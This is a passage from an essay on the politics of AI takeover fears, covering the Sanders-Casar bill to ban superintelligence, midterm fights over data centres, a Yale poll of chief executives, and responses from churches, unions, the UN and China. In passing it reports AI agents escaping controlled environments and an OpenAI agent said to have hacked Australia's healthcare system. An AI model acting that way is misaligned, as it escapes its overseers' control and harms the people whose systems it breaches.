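| Bernie Sanders | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Main reason for the ban | Main reason for the March moratorium | A constant theme | Wants international agreements |
| Josh Hawley | Compulsory testing | One reason for testing | A reason for separate legislation | A long-standing theme | Wants to cut ties in AI |
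| Steve Bannon | Prohibition until it is safe and the public agrees | Signed the 2025 statement | Fears for young workers | A constant theme | Not a reason he gives for limits |

Politicians who agree on limits on AI for different reasons may not stay allies for long. Someone mainly worried about jobs might be satisfied with retraining or compensation, which would do nothing about an AI system that escapes control. A ban on superintelligence would not save an office job that existing software can do.

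### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced plans for a bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders' office described the bill as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, though some reports treated it as already before Congress. Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September, and Casar the House version the next day.

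The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. The threshold is ten times the upper limit in the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The department's head would adjust it every year, which partly addresses Sacks's complaint that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper.

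The ban's scope depends on how the law defines superintelligence, which its sponsors have described in two ways. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second description is closer to artificial general intelligence than to superintelligence, and a lawyer could argue that it covers some models already on sale.

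Both descriptions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, whatever its intentions. This addresses the takeover argument directly, but regulators would have to judge whether a system could do something no system has ever done.

Under the bill, people who recklessly broke some of the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence worldwide, with export controls as one tool.

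Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Employees risk more by supporting this bill than by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, because the bill would stop work at their own companies and their employers had not endorsed it. Their support is therefore stronger evidence of concern.

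Neither version has become law. The House sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate sent its own to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress passes neither by early January 2027, both will lapse and the sponsors would then have to start again.

Sanders prepared for that on 2 December by telling the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only a president can formally declare one. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, describes the speech as part of a political strategy centred on human survival. Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, which would help with hearings, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and would probably face a veto from Trump.

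Several proposals in Congress respond to the loss of control over AI, but only the one from Sanders and Casar would forbid a whole class of AI. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reports. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants mandatory safeguards and testing.

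### Data centres on the ballot

In the November elections, candidates talked about data centres far more than about takeover. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that voters' anger over data centres helped them in important races. Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centres to defeat sitting Republicans.

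Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own technology could wipe out humanity. He used the warning mainly to attack the people who gave it. NDTV Profit reports that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat backed by the industry's main political network, said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had started to change their tactics before the vote because of a backlash from both parties.

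Voters passed 46 of the 47 local measures to restrict data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress, but it is less clear than he suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, notes in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or required approval. Voters could also support any of them because they feared higher electricity bills, even if they weren't worried about superintelligence.

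Local bans may not slow AI much either, because companies can build elsewhere. Cato mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

Casar still called the results an "early tremor" of a political earthquake over AI, and wanted the new House majority to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant forests for the paper. Investigations are easier to deliver than a ban because they don't need 60 Senate votes or the president's signature.

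### What the chief executives told Yale

In the same week as Trump's posts, the Yale School of Management held a private meeting of business leaders in Washington. In an anonymous poll there, 93 per cent said Trump was wrong to call AI's potential for catastrophe a hoax, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*. The jabarpos.id article reports that dozens of executives attended, but not how many answered. Yale surveyed 70 at its meeting the year before, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025). If as many answered in 2026, about 65 rejected Trump's claim.

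Yale polled the people who came to its own event, so they were not a random sample of American chief executives. The organiser, the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, is also a public critic of the president. *Behind closed doors, our top CEOs say Trump is bad for business* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) described those at the 2025 meeting as mainly Republicans. If the 2026 group was similar, the result is harder to dismiss as partisan.

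The guests are useful to poll because many don't sell AI. They included the heads of Motorola Solutions, the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning. Many executives did not want to contradict the administration publicly, so an anonymous poll may reveal more than their speeches. That reluctance also helps explain why so few large companies mention takeover in their reports, though it can't explain silence that began before Trump returned to office.

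An executive who rejected the word "hoax" could have been thinking of people misusing AI, such as hackers or someone engineering a virus, rather than of a takeover. At a conference in Singapore in October, Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who founded the Indian drug company Biocon, said AI could threaten human existence because people might use it to design new pathogens, The Business Times reports. Chris Layden, who runs the staffing company Kelly and was one of the few Yale guests to speak openly, wanted leaders to take both AI's dangers and competition with China seriously, and asked for a national plan to prepare workers.

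In the same Yale poll, 88 per cent thought Trump should raise cooperation on AI safety with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was about to visit Washington. About three-quarters expected that Trump would not push for shared limits. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but that agreement does not show that Trump pushed for limits.

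Other executives, at Salesforce, SharkNinja and PepsiCo, pushed back against warnings of AI doom in October, according to *Let AI go 'a little bit rogue,' says SharkNinja CIO* (Gerut, 2026). The chief information officer of SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, would rather find AI's limits herself than leave that to someone else. This is reasonable for a test that people can stop, though OpenAI also thought it was running such a test in July.

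### Churches, unions and campaigners

The Vatican takes warnings of an AI takeover seriously but treats them as warnings about war. *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note it published in January 2025 under Pope Francis, reports researchers' concern that AI poses an "existential risk" and says this demands serious attention. The passage is about autonomous weapons, which people build and deploy on purpose.

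In May 2025 Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Some evangelical leaders and a papal adviser have gone further and adopted the takeover warning, signing the call to prohibit superintelligence. Religious traditions that already teach people to be humble about their power can agree with the warning's conclusion without accepting a laboratory's 10 per cent estimate.

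Trade unions have mostly bargained over AI instead of debating extinction. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. Unions also have mixed interests, because data centres give construction workers jobs. The March moratorium bill reflected this, as it provided for union labour on future sites rather than an end to building.

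Environmental groups also object to data centres, but for other reasons. In December 2025 more than 230 of them asked Congress for a national moratorium on new ones, citing energy, water and the climate. People who fear an AI takeover could support the same moratorium, but unlike the environmental groups, they would still object to a data centre that ran on clean power.

Digital rights groups come closest to combining the two concerns. Evan Greer, who directs Fight for the Future, said that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should take them seriously when they say their technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevents more. She also sees swarms of AI agents and people killing one another with AI as part of the same threat. The critics who organised against the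 2023 pause letter were much less willing to accept that AI agents pose such a threat.

### The United Nations, China and the Global South

On the day Sanders introduced his bill, Sam Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. They urged governments to work together and warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who doesn't run an AI company, also spoke to the Council.

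The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, accepted the warnings in June 2023, saying that the loudest came from AI's developers and that the world must take them seriously. He has since put at least as much weight on autonomous weapons and on the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't. In 2025 he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", which could refer to an AI takeover or to autonomous weapons.

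Governments have also had to respond to real intrusions. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said in his December speech that Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. Sanders called it the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government. He also quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. "AI-assisted" suggests that people directed those attacks, so only the Australian case resembles loss of control.

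China's government accepts the danger in principle but rejects the remedy many Americans propose. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says AI should always remain under human control, and its 2024 safety framework lists uncontrollable AI among future risks. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and China sees American restrictions on chip exports as this kind of obstruction. The New Republic reports that in September 2026 Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's latest warnings. Trump cited that response as a reason not to slow down. Supporters of a slowdown can cite the earlier documents as a reason to negotiate.

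China has presented itself as an ally of poorer countries on AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The resolution treats having too little AI as the problem for most of the world.

To those countries, a halt could look like an attempt to lock in the lead of the countries that already have advanced AI. The United States and China would lead the enforcement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, and Sanders' bill mentions export controls. India has made a similar objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has refused to join for more than half a century because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. A ban on superintelligence would be fairer in one respect, because nobody already has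 it. But an agreement that froze AI at today's level would leave the most capable models, and the money they earn, in the United States and China.

This objection is about fairness, and it could be right even if the danger is real. A takeover by a system built in California would also harm Kenya and Indonesia. Their governments therefore have reasons to want a treaty, but also to refuse one that gives them no share of the benefits and no say in enforcement.

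### Who relies on the companies' word?

Sanders calls AI executives oligarchs, yet he relies heavily on warnings from them and from AI researchers. He told the Senate not to take his opinion, because he was no expert, and then quoted Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Elon Musk. Quoting the executives is consistent with his criticism of them if the warnings hurt the executives who give them, but people who call the warnings marketing deny that they do. Hinton and Bengio are safer sources for Sanders because neither runs an AI company.

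The European Commission was more trusting of executives. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. Documents obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties showed that the Commission had based this claim partly on statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Dozens of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim. Von der Leyen was repeating a forecast of progress rather than an admission of danger, and all three men would gain if governments and investors believed it.

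Trump distrusts the executives who warn about AI, but not executives in general. On the day he called the danger a hoax, he phoned Huang during a podcast interview, and they agreed that people worried too much about AI.

The positions that unions, churches and poorer countries take on AI depend less on what companies say. A screenwriter can see how AI affects her contract, and a government knows how few chips it has. These positions would hardly change if Amodei said he had been exaggerating, whereas Sanders's speech relies on Amodei's claims.
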